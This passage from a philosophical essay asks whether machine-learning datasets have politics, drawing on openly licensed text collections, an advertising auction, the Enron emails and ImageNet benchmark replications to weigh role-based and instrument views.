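A choice about a dataset resembles the harvester if it was made for ordinary reasons, predictably moves jobs, money or control from some people to others, and had a workable alternative that would have moved them differently. The hypothetical hiring firm's choice of label fits if the analyst picked employee retention over sales only because payroll already had the retention records. The faulty filter in the grant dataset doesn't seem to fit, because there is no sign that it favoured one group of firms over another.

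The largest real example is probably the way developers collect text to train language models. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes the public internet as the standard source. Copyright protects much of this text, and developers often pay its authors nothing. The paper cites one estimate that paying them, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

Nobody had to plan the transfer from writers to AI companies, because the web was the biggest and cheapest source of text. The loss is harder to measure than it was in the tomato fields, and some countries' laws permit this kind of copying, so people disagree about whether authors have lost anything they were owed. Many more websites began blocking AI companies' crawlers in mid-2023, and authors have sued. Developers now know that many authors object, so it is difficult to keep calling the result unintended.

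Smaller choices can work the same way, even in a project that sets out to treat authors better. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of text that is either out of copyright or under a licence allowing anyone to use, change and share it. To find suitable web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl's archive for licence markers. Many of the matches were wrong, for example because the licence covered a photograph on the page but not the text. People therefore had to check the sites by hand, and they checked only the 1,000 with the most text, so a small blog could be left out even if its text was properly licensed.

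This may have affected how well models trained on the collection perform. Kandpal and colleagues trained small models of identical design on several collections. The model trained on their data did best on tests of scientific and scholarly knowledge, but significantly worse on some tests of everyday common sense than models trained on ordinary web text. They suggest that the collection may lack relevant material, noting that it has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sport. The resemblance to the harvester is fairly weak here, because no blogger loses a livelihood by being left out and some would prefer to be.

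The collection's language filter is more like the steps in front of the library. It removes text that isn't in English, which will probably make the resulting models less useful to people who speak other languages, although nobody intended to harm them. Other people can compensate by building more collections. *The German Commons* (2025) describes one with 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, taken from sources other than the web. It also reports that KL3M, an English collection made mostly from government records, has 1.35 trillion tokens. That gap may partly reflect how much people have published under open licences in each language, and it isn't the result of a filter.

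How long such choices matter depends on how long the dataset stays the same. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, reinterpret Winner using the work of the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Arendt thought that the things people make stand between them like a table, which both connects and separates those who sit around it. On this reading, Moses's bridges not only stopped buses but also helped create a world in which segregation was a normal part of life, and they could do this only because they were durable. Longo and Coeckelbergh assume that the bridges had a racist purpose, but the point about durability does not depend on that assumption.

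They contrast the bridges with social media algorithms. TikTok's feed keeps adjusting to what people watch, so it is not a stable object that treats everyone the same way year after year. They conclude that such algorithms are political in a different way, through a process that never becomes fixed, although platforms also have more stable features, such as moderation policies.

Some datasets are fixed, while others keep changing. The first version of the Common Pile records licences as they stood in late 2024, even if the owners have changed them since, and everyone who trains on that version inherits the same omissions. A company that retrains its model every night on the latest clicks has a different dataset every morning. Winner's comparison with laws fits the Common Pile much better than it fits the company's dataset.

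### Whether web-scale collections require concentrated control

Someone might reasonably put web-scale datasets in the same category as railways. Current models learn from trillions of tokens, and gathering and cleaning that much text takes money and machines. If the text is unlicensed, a developer may face lawsuits with damages in the billions. Sharing the collection also becomes risky, and copyright complaints have already led to the removal of some public datasets, including the Pile. The strong claim, in Winner's sense, would be that a collection of this size cannot exist unless a few organisations control it.

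Openly licensed collections are a good test of whether a dataset's size itself requires central control, because they remove the legal reason for secrecy. If it does, we would expect even these collections to be centrally controlled.

Kandpal and colleagues, 27 authors from thirteen institutions, including universities, companies, nonprofits and a US government laboratory, built the Common Pile from 30 sources, ranging from patents to chat logs. They released the data and the code that produced it, so anyone who dislikes one of their rules can change it and build another version. People disagree about the rules, but no central authority had to choose between the Common Pile and KL3M. KL3M's makers rejected a common licence that Kandpal and colleagues accept, and ended up with almost nothing but government documents.

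Kandpal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model called Comma on a trillion tokens of this text and compared it with models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. Comma did better on more than half of the benchmarks and was particularly good at writing code. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Meta's Llama 2.

But those rivals came out in 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both versions of Comma on most benchmarks. The researchers had to go through their mixture about twice to reach even two trillion tokens, repeating some sources up to 16 times. So the strong claim is false for collections that can train a decent small model, but we can't tell from the Common Pile whether it holds for the largest collections, because the Common Pile is much too small.

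Later comparisons were less favourable to open collections. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares datasets by the scores of models trained on them. Comma's data and the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection, scored below every curated dataset with mixed or unspecified licences, at every scale. A third collection, MixtureVitae, nearly matched the average of FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, but almost entirely because of two tests that reward practice with instructions and questions. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. Licensing may not explain even that gap, since the collections also differ in how their makers filtered and mixed the text.

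*MixtureVitae* (2025) concludes that capable models don't depend on indiscriminate scraping of copyrighted text. The dataset includes a good deal of synthetic text, written by AI models with permissive licences. But we can't tell from a model's permissive licence what its developers trained it on. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out because nobody had established whether people can freely license the output of a model that learned from unlicensed text. If open collections come to rely on text from models that only a few companies can afford to train, some of the concentrated control will return.

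Open collections also depend on a few large archives, such as Common Crawl for web pages and Software Heritage for code. Many projects would suffer if one of these closed. This dependence is a weakness, but it isn't the kind of authority Engels described, because an archive doesn't have to direct the people who use it.

Winner remarks that a ship at sea may need a captain and an obedient crew, but a ship parked at the dock needs only a caretaker. A finished dataset is more like the ship at the dock. People have to coordinate to build it, but afterwards anyone with enough storage can keep a copy without coordinating with others who have one.

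All of this concerns internal conditions, or who must control the dataset. The external question is how large datasets affect the distribution of power in society. Open licences may not help much here, because they also let the biggest companies use the text, and those with the most computers can get the most out of it. The tomato harvester also came from a public university, and the large growers were the ones who could afford to use it.

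The weak claim is more plausible, at least for unlicensed text. Collecting it on a huge scale is strongly compatible with control by a few companies that can pay for lawyers and keep their data private. These companies could say they have no choice because a good model needs everyone's text. Winner worried about such arguments, in which people dismiss a moral objection as "no way to run a railroad". Engineers can test part of the argument by measuring how much worse a model gets without the unlicensed text. If the loss were the 0.05 that separated MixtureVitae from FineWeb-Edu on those nine tests, somebody would still have to decide whether avoiding it justified using people's work without their agreement.

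## The view that an artefact is political through its role in a social system

The tomato harvester favoured large growers partly because of how farm ownership and tomato sales worked in California. In a region where small farms shared their machines, the same design might have harmed small growers much less. Some philosophers and social scientists conclude that an artefact is political because of the part it plays in a sociotechnical system, which is the whole arrangement of artefacts, people, rules and organisations. They argue that we should look for politics in that system rather than in the machine or its users alone.

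Hutchinson and colleagues hold a version of this view about datasets but state it in a few lines. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, defend a similar view about AI in general at much greater length.

### An auction that showed women fewer adverts

Johnson and Verdicchio's main example comes from online advertising. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, describe a field test in 190 countries of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser set it up to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw it.

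The published version of *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) attributes the skew towards men to advertising prices, rather than to a preference that a programmer wrote into the code or that the algorithm learned from prejudiced users. Younger women cost more to advertise to because many advertisers want to reach them, so an algorithm that maximises views for the money will end up showing the advert to men.

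Suppose an employer will pay up to €0.60 for each person who sees its advert. One shop offers €0.80 to reach young women, and another offers €0.50 to reach young men. The platform sells each space to the highest bidder. (Real auctions also depend on how likely the user is to click.) The employer's advert is then shown to the young men but not the young women, even though the code that compares the bids need not refer to gender.

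If the first shop cut its offer to €0.50, the job advert would reach both groups without any change to the code. This is why Johnson and Verdicchio say the result came from the code together with the advertisers' budgets, popular ideas about who buys what, and the platform's wish to please its customers. But the code matters too, because the platform could leave the bids alone and change the rule instead, for instance by letting employers reserve half their views for women. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help, and object only to the assumption that better code is enough.

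The same auction could also distort a dataset. Suppose a recruiter gets the platform's log of everyone who clicked on the advert and trains a model on it to find people interested in technical jobs. The log would contain more men, partly because more men were shown the advert. Every row would be true, but someone who looked only at the rows might conclude that women were less interested. The recruiter would have to know about the auction to spot the mistake. An engineer could then correct much of it by counting clicks per view. Sometimes we need to know about the surrounding system to get the facts right, but nobody has to settle a conflict of interests.

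### Whether a value can be in code

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue, more generally, that nobody can put values inside code. They define a value as whatever a person or group considers important. Social values are abstract, and people keep reinterpreting them. Respect for persons, for example, had no connection with medicine until the 1970s, when people began to take it to mean that doctors must get informed consent before experimenting on their patients. Code is a string of ones and zeros in a machine, so values and code are "ontologically distinct", or different kinds of thing. A programmer may use zero for "male" and one for "female", but the numbers mean this only because people have agreed that they do. Bias is even harder to find in the code, because it appears only when the system runs and people interpret what it has done.

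This view seems much like Pitt's, who looked at a bridge and found only brick and stone. But Pitt places the values in people, while Johnson and Verdicchio think it is a mistake to choose between the artefact and people's perceptions of it. People's reasons for attributing values to an artefact can include what it is made of and what happens when somebody uses it.

The argument about kinds of thing doesn't show very much. A meaning is a different kind of thing from ink, but we still say that a printed sentence has a meaning, and this rarely confuses anyone. Like Pitt's argument, it also doesn't help someone who thinks datasets are purely technical, because it rules out accuracy along with fairness. Johnson and Verdicchio concede part of this. They don't mind if programmers call a line of code an instance of some value, as long as it helps them work, but they think this way of talking misleads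 everyone else.

The argument is even weaker for datasets made of text. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to talk from the messages people sent it on Twitter. Trolls coordinated to teach it abuse, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the racism wasn't in Tay's algorithm, which could presumably have learned politeness from polite people. But it would be strange to say that there was nothing racist in the messages it learned from, because a racist message expresses contempt for people in a way that a line of code for copying messages doesn't.

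Still, a dataset can contain expressions of a value without promoting it. A moderator could label the trolls' messages as abuse and use them to train a filter that removes racist posts. Whether the collection spreads or reduces racism depends on the labels and on what people do with the model. This seems a better argument for the role view than the argument about kinds of thing, because it works even if we grant that the messages themselves are racist.

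### Van de Poel's account of embedded values

Johnson and Verdicchio argue mainly against the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who thinks that designers can embed values in AI systems. Van de Poel distinguishes the value that designers intend, the value that an artefact embodies, and the value that people actually realise by using it. In his view, an artefact embodies a value if people designed it for that value and if using it properly tends to promote the value because of that design.

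A sea dyke that works embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, because it fails to promote well-being. A bread knife can kill, but it doesn't embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

Johnson and Verdicchio object that designers can pay attention to a value throughout their work without producing something that has the value in it. Their example is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose its designers intended it to defend Israeli lives, and it does so until Hamas finds a new tactic and some missiles get through, although the code hasn't changed. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has been "disembedded", and whether Hamas did it. They add that different people see different values in the same system. Israelis may see protection, while others see a tool of hegemony.

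Van de Poel has a reply to the first point. He expects realised values to differ from embodied ones, and says that a single accident in exceptional circumstances doesn't show that a self-driving car is unsafe. Iron Dome could likewise still embody the defence of lives on the day it failed. His position is more awkward if the new tactic becomes routine. Proper use would then no longer protect people, so by his definition the system would seem to have lost the value, even though its code hadn't changed. He could accept this, but then what an artefact embodies would depend partly on the world around it, which is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio wanted to show.

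Another objection to van de Poel is that he doesn't make clear whether the values are supposed to be in the code itself or in the larger system. This seems unfair, because he describes an AI system as a combination of artefacts, people and institutions, along with software agents and the rules that govern them. He suggests that institutions are often a good place to start for changing a system's values. He also treats an artefact as a physical structure plus a plan for using it, so two physically identical objects can embody different values if people have different plans for them.

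The larger disagreement is about designers' intentions. On van de Poel's account, the advertising auction doesn't embody a preference for men, however many women miss the advert, because nobody designed it to have that effect. He would say that it fails to embody fairness, and that once the designers know the effect keeps happening, they are obliged to change the design. Johnson and Verdicchio give designers much less authority. In their view, the women who didn't see the advert may also judge what the system's values are, even though they never used it.

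### The argument about datasets

Hutchinson and colleagues wrote mainly about how to make dataset work accountable, for which they propose a set of documents. Their argument about politics is short. They say that engineering artefacts are "imbued with politics via their roles in sociopolitical systems", for which they cite Winner and the philosopher of engineering Steven Goldman, and that datasets are likewise inseparable from politics. We can set this out as follows:

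1. Engineered artefacts acquire politics through their roles in sociopolitical systems.
2. Machine-learning datasets are engineered artefacts.
3. So machine-learning datasets are inseparable from politics.

Hutchinson and colleagues focus mainly on the second premise. They first compare datasets to infrastructure, such as computer networks, which many people share and build on without thinking about it until something breaks. A benchmark becomes more valuable as more people use it, because researchers can compare each new score with more of the old ones. But the prizes go to people who invent algorithms, while those who collect and clean the data get little credit. Hutchinson and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which people document this work badly because nobody values it, then value it even less because the finished dataset looks as if it had always existed.

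Three of the same authors had made a similar comparison a year earlier. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, list four things that datasets do as infrastructure:

- Their contents and categories determine what a model learns to recognise.
- Well-known benchmarks influence what researchers count as progress.
- Researchers use them as biologists use the fruit fly, as a convenient substitute for something more complicated.
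- Companies take methods that researchers developed on public datasets and apply them to their own, much larger ones.

They also think that once a dataset is in daily use, people forget the decisions behind it and begin to treat it as neutral.

Hutchinson and colleagues argue that making datasets is a kind of engineering. Unlike scientists, who want to know that something is true, engineers want to know how to get something done. People build datasets for particular purposes, so we should judge a dataset by whether it serves its purpose. Dataset makers also have to keep revising their goals, and their working cultures are much like those of programmers.

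They add that a dataset is a simplified model of reality, like the models engineers use to test a design before building it. Such a model keeps some features of the world and leaves out others, depending on its purpose. The firm's table of past hires, for example, might record how much each person sold but not that one of them sold little because she was always helping her colleagues.

One of the paper's five reasons for calling dataset work engineering is that the work is political. The argument would be circular if its second premise depended on that reason, but the other four reasons make a good case without it.

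### From having a role to being inseparable

The premises don't show that datasets are inseparable from politics. If artefacts get their politics from their roles, then a dataset is political when it has a political role, but showing that it always has one would require a further premise. Similarly, some hammers are used in burglaries, but this doesn't make hammers inseparable from crime.

"Inseparable" could mean that any dataset might acquire a political role, or that every dataset has one all the time. The first claim is probably true, since even rainfall records can help an insurer decide which districts to stop covering, but it allows for plenty of datasets that never acquire a political role. The second would mean that no dataset is purely technical, but to establish it we would have to check an enormous number of datasets or define politics so broadly that everything counts.

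The view could also mean, more modestly, that we can't tell whether a dataset is political by looking only at the file. This claim does follow from the first premise, and it is useful. Someone who says that a dataset is purely technical should have to tell us what people are using it for.

Every dataset leaves things out, as any simplified model does, but an omission is political only if it affects somebody's interests. Simplification alone therefore doesn't make a dataset political. The iris table leaves out how the flowers smelled, which harms nobody. The table of past hires leaves out how helpful an employee was to colleagues, and that employee might lose their job if the firm used the table to decide whom to keep.

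Hutchinson and colleagues cite three works for the claim that datasets are inseparable from politics, including Denton and colleagues' paper and *Critiquing Big Data* (Crawford, Miltner and Gray, 2014). *Critiquing Big Data* introduces a collection of articles. It mentions uses of big data from astronomy to policing, but the articles on sampling and bias deal mostly with social media and phone apps. For instance, users of the location app Foursquare were mostly urban and comparatively privileged, so policies based on their movements might neglect everyone else.

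They do make one claim about all datasets: "Data sets are not, and can never be, neutral and theory-free repositories". They argue that researchers have to interpret data, and that each researcher has their own way of seeing. This is a good reason to think that all datasets depend on theory, but it doesn't show that they are all political. A botanist can't measure a petal without some idea of where it ends, but two botanists can disagree about that without disagreeing about who should get what.

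The third work, Prabhu and Birhane's *Large image datasets* (2020), examined collections of photographs that researchers had gathered from the web. It lists six well-known collections or families of collections, and puts the number of consensual images in each at zero. One of them, Tiny Images, has 79 million pictures, and its makers had reported that 23% contained people. Using reverse image search, Prabhu and Birhane easily identified people in voyeuristic beach pictures and other images taken without consent. Most were women, and they included teachers and medical professionals. A Creative Commons licence doesn't remove the problem, because it covers copyright and not privacy. This is strong evidence about datasets that contain people, but it wouldn't apply to a dataset of flower photographs.

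Denton and colleagues' paper on benchmarks is largely a research plan, with four questions to investigate, but it gives a reason to think that a benchmark might have a political role whatever is in it. ImageNet helped to start a kind of research that needs so much computing power that only large technology companies and major universities can afford it. That probably gave those institutions more say over the field, which is political by Winner's definition. But this happened because ImageNet was so successful, and a benchmark that few people use won't have the same effect.

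All this supports the claim that many influential datasets have political roles. It doesn't tell us much about the rest.

### The Enron emails

If an artefact is political because of its role in a social system, its politics should change when that role changes. The emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, are a good test of this claim.

In February 2002 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told its staff to investigate whether anyone had manipulated energy prices in the western United States. The staff collected an enormous amount of material, including Enron's emails, from at least 200 companies and other bodies. In FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003), the commissioners decided to publish nearly all of it so that the public could understand the evidence behind their decisions. Three respondents objected that the material included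 employees' personal information and private conversations. The commissioners called this "unfortunate", but thought the public's need for the full record was more important and that removing the private parts would take too long. They gave companies three days to point out things like social security numbers.

FERC published the record on 26 March 2003. The same day, its staff concluded that an imbalance of supply and demand, together with a badly designed market, had made manipulation easy (FERC, *Commission Readies Tough Action Based on Staff Report Citing Market Manipulation*, 2003).

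After Enron missed the deadline, its employees began ringing FERC's hotline, worried that their personal information was on the internet, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003). FERC took the emails down on 7 April, the day a court ordered it to, and its staff spent months going through 124,697 documents that people wanted removed. In its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) and the two orders before it, FERC decided to put back 95,612 of these documents and withhold 29,085, not counting later changes. The documents it withheld as irrelevant to the investigation included performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam.

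In this role the emails were political by almost any definition. They helped the regulator, FERC, to judge powerful companies and the public to judge FERC. FERC also had to weigh the employees' privacy against these uses.

The emails then became research data. According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset*, Leslie Kaelbling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought a copy that turned out to have many faults, and people at the research institute SRI, who were building a software assistant that could learn, repaired it. The version they released has about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers, and leaves out the attachments. In *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, Klimt and Yang started with 619,446 raw messages and removed folders that seemed computer-generated, because the employees didn't appear to have used them directly. Researchers have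 since cited the corpus in thousands of articles.

People in the two roles need different things from the same emails. A missing attachment could ruin a piece of evidence, but it hardly matters to someone studying how people sort their mail. FERC withheld spam because it had nothing to do with energy prices, but a researcher building a spam filter would want it. Even a seemingly technical question, such as whether the file is complete, depends on what people want the file for.

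Pitt could reply that only the users have changed. That reasonably describes Kaelbling and the team at SRI, who chose to do something new with the emails. It fits less well for a student who downloads the corpus ten years later because everyone else in the field uses it. She didn't give the corpus that role, and she can't change it by herself. Van de Poel's account may do better, since he could say that the researchers redesigned the artefact when they gave it a new plan of use. The example is a little awkward for Hutchinson and colleagues, because the engineering of the dataset began when somebody cleaned up the emails, not when Enron's employees wrote them.

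The change of role didn't remove all the politics, either. FERC had justified exposing the employees on the grounds that the public needed to understand its decisions. Someone testing a mail-sorting program can't give that reason, but the employees are just as exposed. According to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, EDRM stopped providing two of the three versions it had distributed because they still contained personal information.

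So the role view has to allow that a dataset's contents matter too. A home telephone number in the Enron emails can cause trouble for its owner whether the emails are used as evidence or as research data, as long as strangers can read them. The iris table contains nothing like this, so a student trying out an algorithm on it can ignore Fisher's purposes more easily than a student using the Enron emails can ignore the employees.

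## The view that many datasets are technical instruments

A student who tries out an algorithm on the iris dataset wants to learn about the algorithm. The flowers matter mainly because everyone else has used the same ones. Many machine-learning researchers think of benchmarks this way, as instruments for testing algorithms. They can accept that hiring records and the Enron emails raise political questions, but they claim that people can build and judge many other datasets by how well they work as measuring tools, without taking sides over who should get what.

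### Comparing methods without trusting anyone

Suppose two research groups each say they have the best program for reading handwritten digits. If each group tests its program on its own examples, we can't tell whether the winner has a better program or examples that are easier to read. A benchmark solves this problem by having both groups train on the same public images, run their programs on the same test images, and count the mistakes.

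In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho says such a contest needs a shared public dataset, a task with a numerical measure of success, competitors, and a public leaderboard. Statisticians had long invited one another to analyse shared data, but an entry could succeed by offering an interesting view of the data, which somebody had to judge. In the mid-1980s, researchers in language processing and biometrics began to fix the measure in advance, with "winners declared algorithmically". Donoho calls this radical in both its clarity and its narrowness.

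In the mid-1980s many funders avoided AI because researchers had promised more than they delivered. Partly because of this distrust, Charles Wayne, a manager at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had NIST create shared speech datasets and judged his programme by the scores. *Datasets* quotes the researcher Kenneth Ward Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

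The method also lets outsiders win. Between 2006 and 2009, 5,169 teams competed for a million dollars by predicting how Netflix subscribers would rate films. A contestant who called himself Simon Funk is often credited with showing how well a technique called matrix factorisation worked. Nobody had to know who he was or where he worked to judge his results. Other researchers had proposed the technique for film recommendations in 1998, but people weren't convinced until they saw its results on the leaderboard.

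This is a good argument for benchmarks, but a slightly awkward one for people who want to keep politics out of them, because shifting authority from senior researchers to a scoring rule is political by Winner's definition. Defenders of benchmarks could reply that the scoring rule has authority only because it measures something real.

People still have to use judgement. Donoho warns that if competitors keep their code secret, others can't find out why a method won, and that the winner of a close contest may have made a few random adjustments and got lucky. Someone also has to choose the task and the measure before the contest starts, so the instrument view depends on whether the results would have been much the same with a different task or measure.

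### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

We have reason to doubt a measuring instrument if an equally good one gives a different result. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked ImageNet this way in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They collected 10,000 new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the same photo-sharing site, Flickr, for pictures from around the same time, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions for checking labels. Then they tested models from about a decade of research, all trained on the original training images.

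Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the original test scored 83% on it and 72% on the new one. But the models' ranking hardly changed. Of eight models the paper lists as examples, none moved more than three places. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, ranked 64th on both tests.

Researchers had been adjusting their models to the original test images for years, so one might suspect that the models had merely learned the quirks of those images. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most time to adjust them. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. A straight line fits the scores well:

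new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a model that scored 60% on the old test would score 46.4% on the new one, losing 13.6 points. A model that scored 80% would score 68.6%, losing only 11.4 points, so the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one.

Recht and colleagues attributed the drop in scores to slightly harder images, and could almost recover the original scores by keeping only the easiest ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team matched the new images to the old. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

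So a score of 83% measures how well a model did on one set of pictures, not how well it recognises objects in general. But the result also shows why researchers need to share a dataset. If a careful attempt to copy a test can move the scores by eleven points, researchers who each collected their own pictures could hardly compare their models.

### ImageNot

The new test set was still a close copy, so its results don't show what would have happened if ImageNet's makers had chosen other categories. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, while keeping its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each.

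They took nouns from WordNet and removed any that ImageNet used. For each remaining noun, they used a language model to search billions of captioned web images for captions close to its dictionary definition. They kept the best matches without having anyone check the pictures, so many labels were wrong. The classes are an arbitrary mixture that includes "cleats" and "batter", with none of ImageNet's dense groups of similar dogs. The two collections look so different that a model could identify which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

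Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine architectures, or designs for neural networks, from scratch on ImageNot. They already knew the ImageNet ranking and might unconsciously have adjusted the training until they reproduced it, so they set the same limit on adjustments for every design in advance. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order. The relative gains also matched, with the best design scoring about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets.

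This is probably the best evidence for the instrument view. People have criticised ImageNet's categories, with good reason in the case of its labels for people, but the categories seem to have had little effect on which of these nine designs performed best. If the field had spent the 2010s competing on different categories, such as cleats, it might well have arrived at the same networks.

The argument has a gap, however, because Salaudeen and Hardt chose architectures that had become influential largely by doing well on ImageNet. A design that researchers abandoned in 2014 because of a poor ImageNet score isn't among the nine, so we don't know whether it would have done better on ImageNot. The two datasets are also alike in that both consist of web pictures that a model must match to a single noun.

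Rankings have changed when the tests differed more. In the 1990s a method called the support vector machine did about as well as neural networks at reading digits, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason why researchers lost interest in neural networks. Neural networks did clearly better on later benchmarks such as ImageNet, so the digit scores, though accurate, were a poor guide to what would work on photographs.

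Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found a similar problem with more practical images. They further trained 19 ImageNet models on six datasets collected for particular jobs and tested whether the models that were better on ImageNet did those jobs better. Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of about three points in classifying proteins in microscope images and about one point in identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. For the other four datasets (eye disease, melanoma, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images), the gain was half a point or less.

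A performance ceiling doesn't explain this for the eye-disease images, because Fang and colleagues got better results by adding more data and varying the training images. A clinic that just picked the top model on the ImageNet leaderboard would therefore have gained very little.

ImageNet has also become less useful as a test for the strongest models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. In one example, a picture shows a dog on a street, and the official label is the dog's breed. A model that names the mailbox and the street sign is marked wrong, although both labels are plausible. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the old scores with scores on more careful labels and found that they were closely related for the weaker half of the models, but less so for the best ones. These are faults in the instrument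 that nobody has an interest in keeping, and engineers can fix them by collecting better labels.

### What a ranking doesn't cover

All this evidence is about comparing designs or models. It doesn't show that a model trained on a benchmark is suitable for use. A downloaded ImageNet model can only assign images to ImageNet's 1,000 categories until someone retrains it. *Datasets* suggests that it is reasonable to use a digit reader trained on MNIST as it is, because there are only ten digits and everyone agrees what they are, but warns against using an ImageNet model this way.

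More often, people take a model trained on ImageNet and train it further for another task. Some of the dataset's biases may survive, but researchers don't yet know how often. The choice of data matters more here than it does for ranking. When Salaudeen and Hardt used the two datasets as starting points for a new task, ImageNet worked better than the noisier ImageNot.

*Datasets* therefore proposes keeping benchmarks separate from the data that goes into products. It predicts that removing every picture with a person in it from an image benchmark would barely change the ranking of models. The ImageNot results make this plausible, though they don't test it directly. If the prediction is right, researchers could avoid many of the harms that critics describe while keeping the benchmark as a measuring instrument.

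That solution isn't available when the data has to be about people. Netflix replaced its subscribers' names with numbers before publishing about 100 million of their film ratings. Two researchers still identified some of the subscribers by comparing these ratings with public ones on the film website IMDb. After lawsuits and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission, Netflix cancelled a planned second competition. The leaderboard may have measured the methods well, but publishing the data still put subscribers' privacy at risk.

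### Whether the rankings hold for language models

Designers trained their ImageNet models on the same pictures, but developers of language models use huge amounts of internet text and often keep the details of that text secret. One model may therefore have trained on material very like the test while another hasn't. In his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt compares this to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not.

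*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs in the same order on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55 with each other.

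Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, which means agreement on about 88% of pairs of models, and the mathematics figure rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from differences in how well the models had been prepared for each benchmark.

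However, the extra training changes what the test measures. A company that plans to adapt a model to its own work wants to know how good the model will be after training, while someone who plans to use it unchanged wants the ordinary score. Zhang and colleagues accept that both scores are useful. Choosing between them is a technical matter once we know what the person needs.

Many benchmarks have no suitable training examples. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead train a model on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding it for whichever answer it gives most often. They tried this on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. In the published scores, those versions averaged 27 points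 higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel's training, the gap almost disappeared, although a version that had learned from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. That seems likely, but their procedure may also have taught the original model some of the skill that the others already had. Wang and Heckel checked that models did about equally well on questions the models hadn't trained on, which rules out simple memorisation but not the possibility that the procedure taught some skill.

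Equal preparation might also improve developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats a benchmark as a game between developers and proves that the game has no Nash equilibrium under the usual rules, meaning that whatever the developers do, at least one of them could do better by changing strategy alone. If the organisers tune every model before testing it, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models' ranking matches their underlying quality.

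These results give the instrument view some support, but only if somebody repairs the instrument first. We don't know whether the repair would work as well for the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and outsiders often can't retrain the models that companies keep private.

Measuring a model correctly on each test doesn't determine how to combine the results into one score. Suppose model A gets 90% in mathematics and 60% in medicine, while model B gets 70% and 75%. If the subjects count equally, A wins by 75 to 72.5. If medicine counts double, B wins by 73.3 to 70. Which model is better overall depends on how much somebody cares about each subject. Hardt adds that in popular multi-task benchmarks, adding some weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top ones. A benchmark that claims to measure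 general ability is therefore much less of a technical instrument than one that measures how often a program misreads a seven.

### Who decides what counts as progress

Critics of benchmarks can accept all of these rankings. In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) call benchmarks "situated, constructed, and highly value-laden", and part of their argument is about how a benchmark affects the field organised around it. Researchers who did best on ImageNet went on to prestigious jobs. AlexNet's victory made neural networks fashionable again, and because these networks improve with more data, technology companies had a strong reason to collect as much as they could.

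Donoho views benchmarks much more favorably, but one of his arguments supports the critics. He thinks that other designs that were easier to explain and needed much less computation could have matched AlexNet's result. If someone had entered one in 2012, the enormous investment that followed might have gone to designs based on it instead. This is compatible with the ImageNot experiment, because a benchmark may rank its entries correctly even though what the industry invests in may depend on who happened to enter that year.

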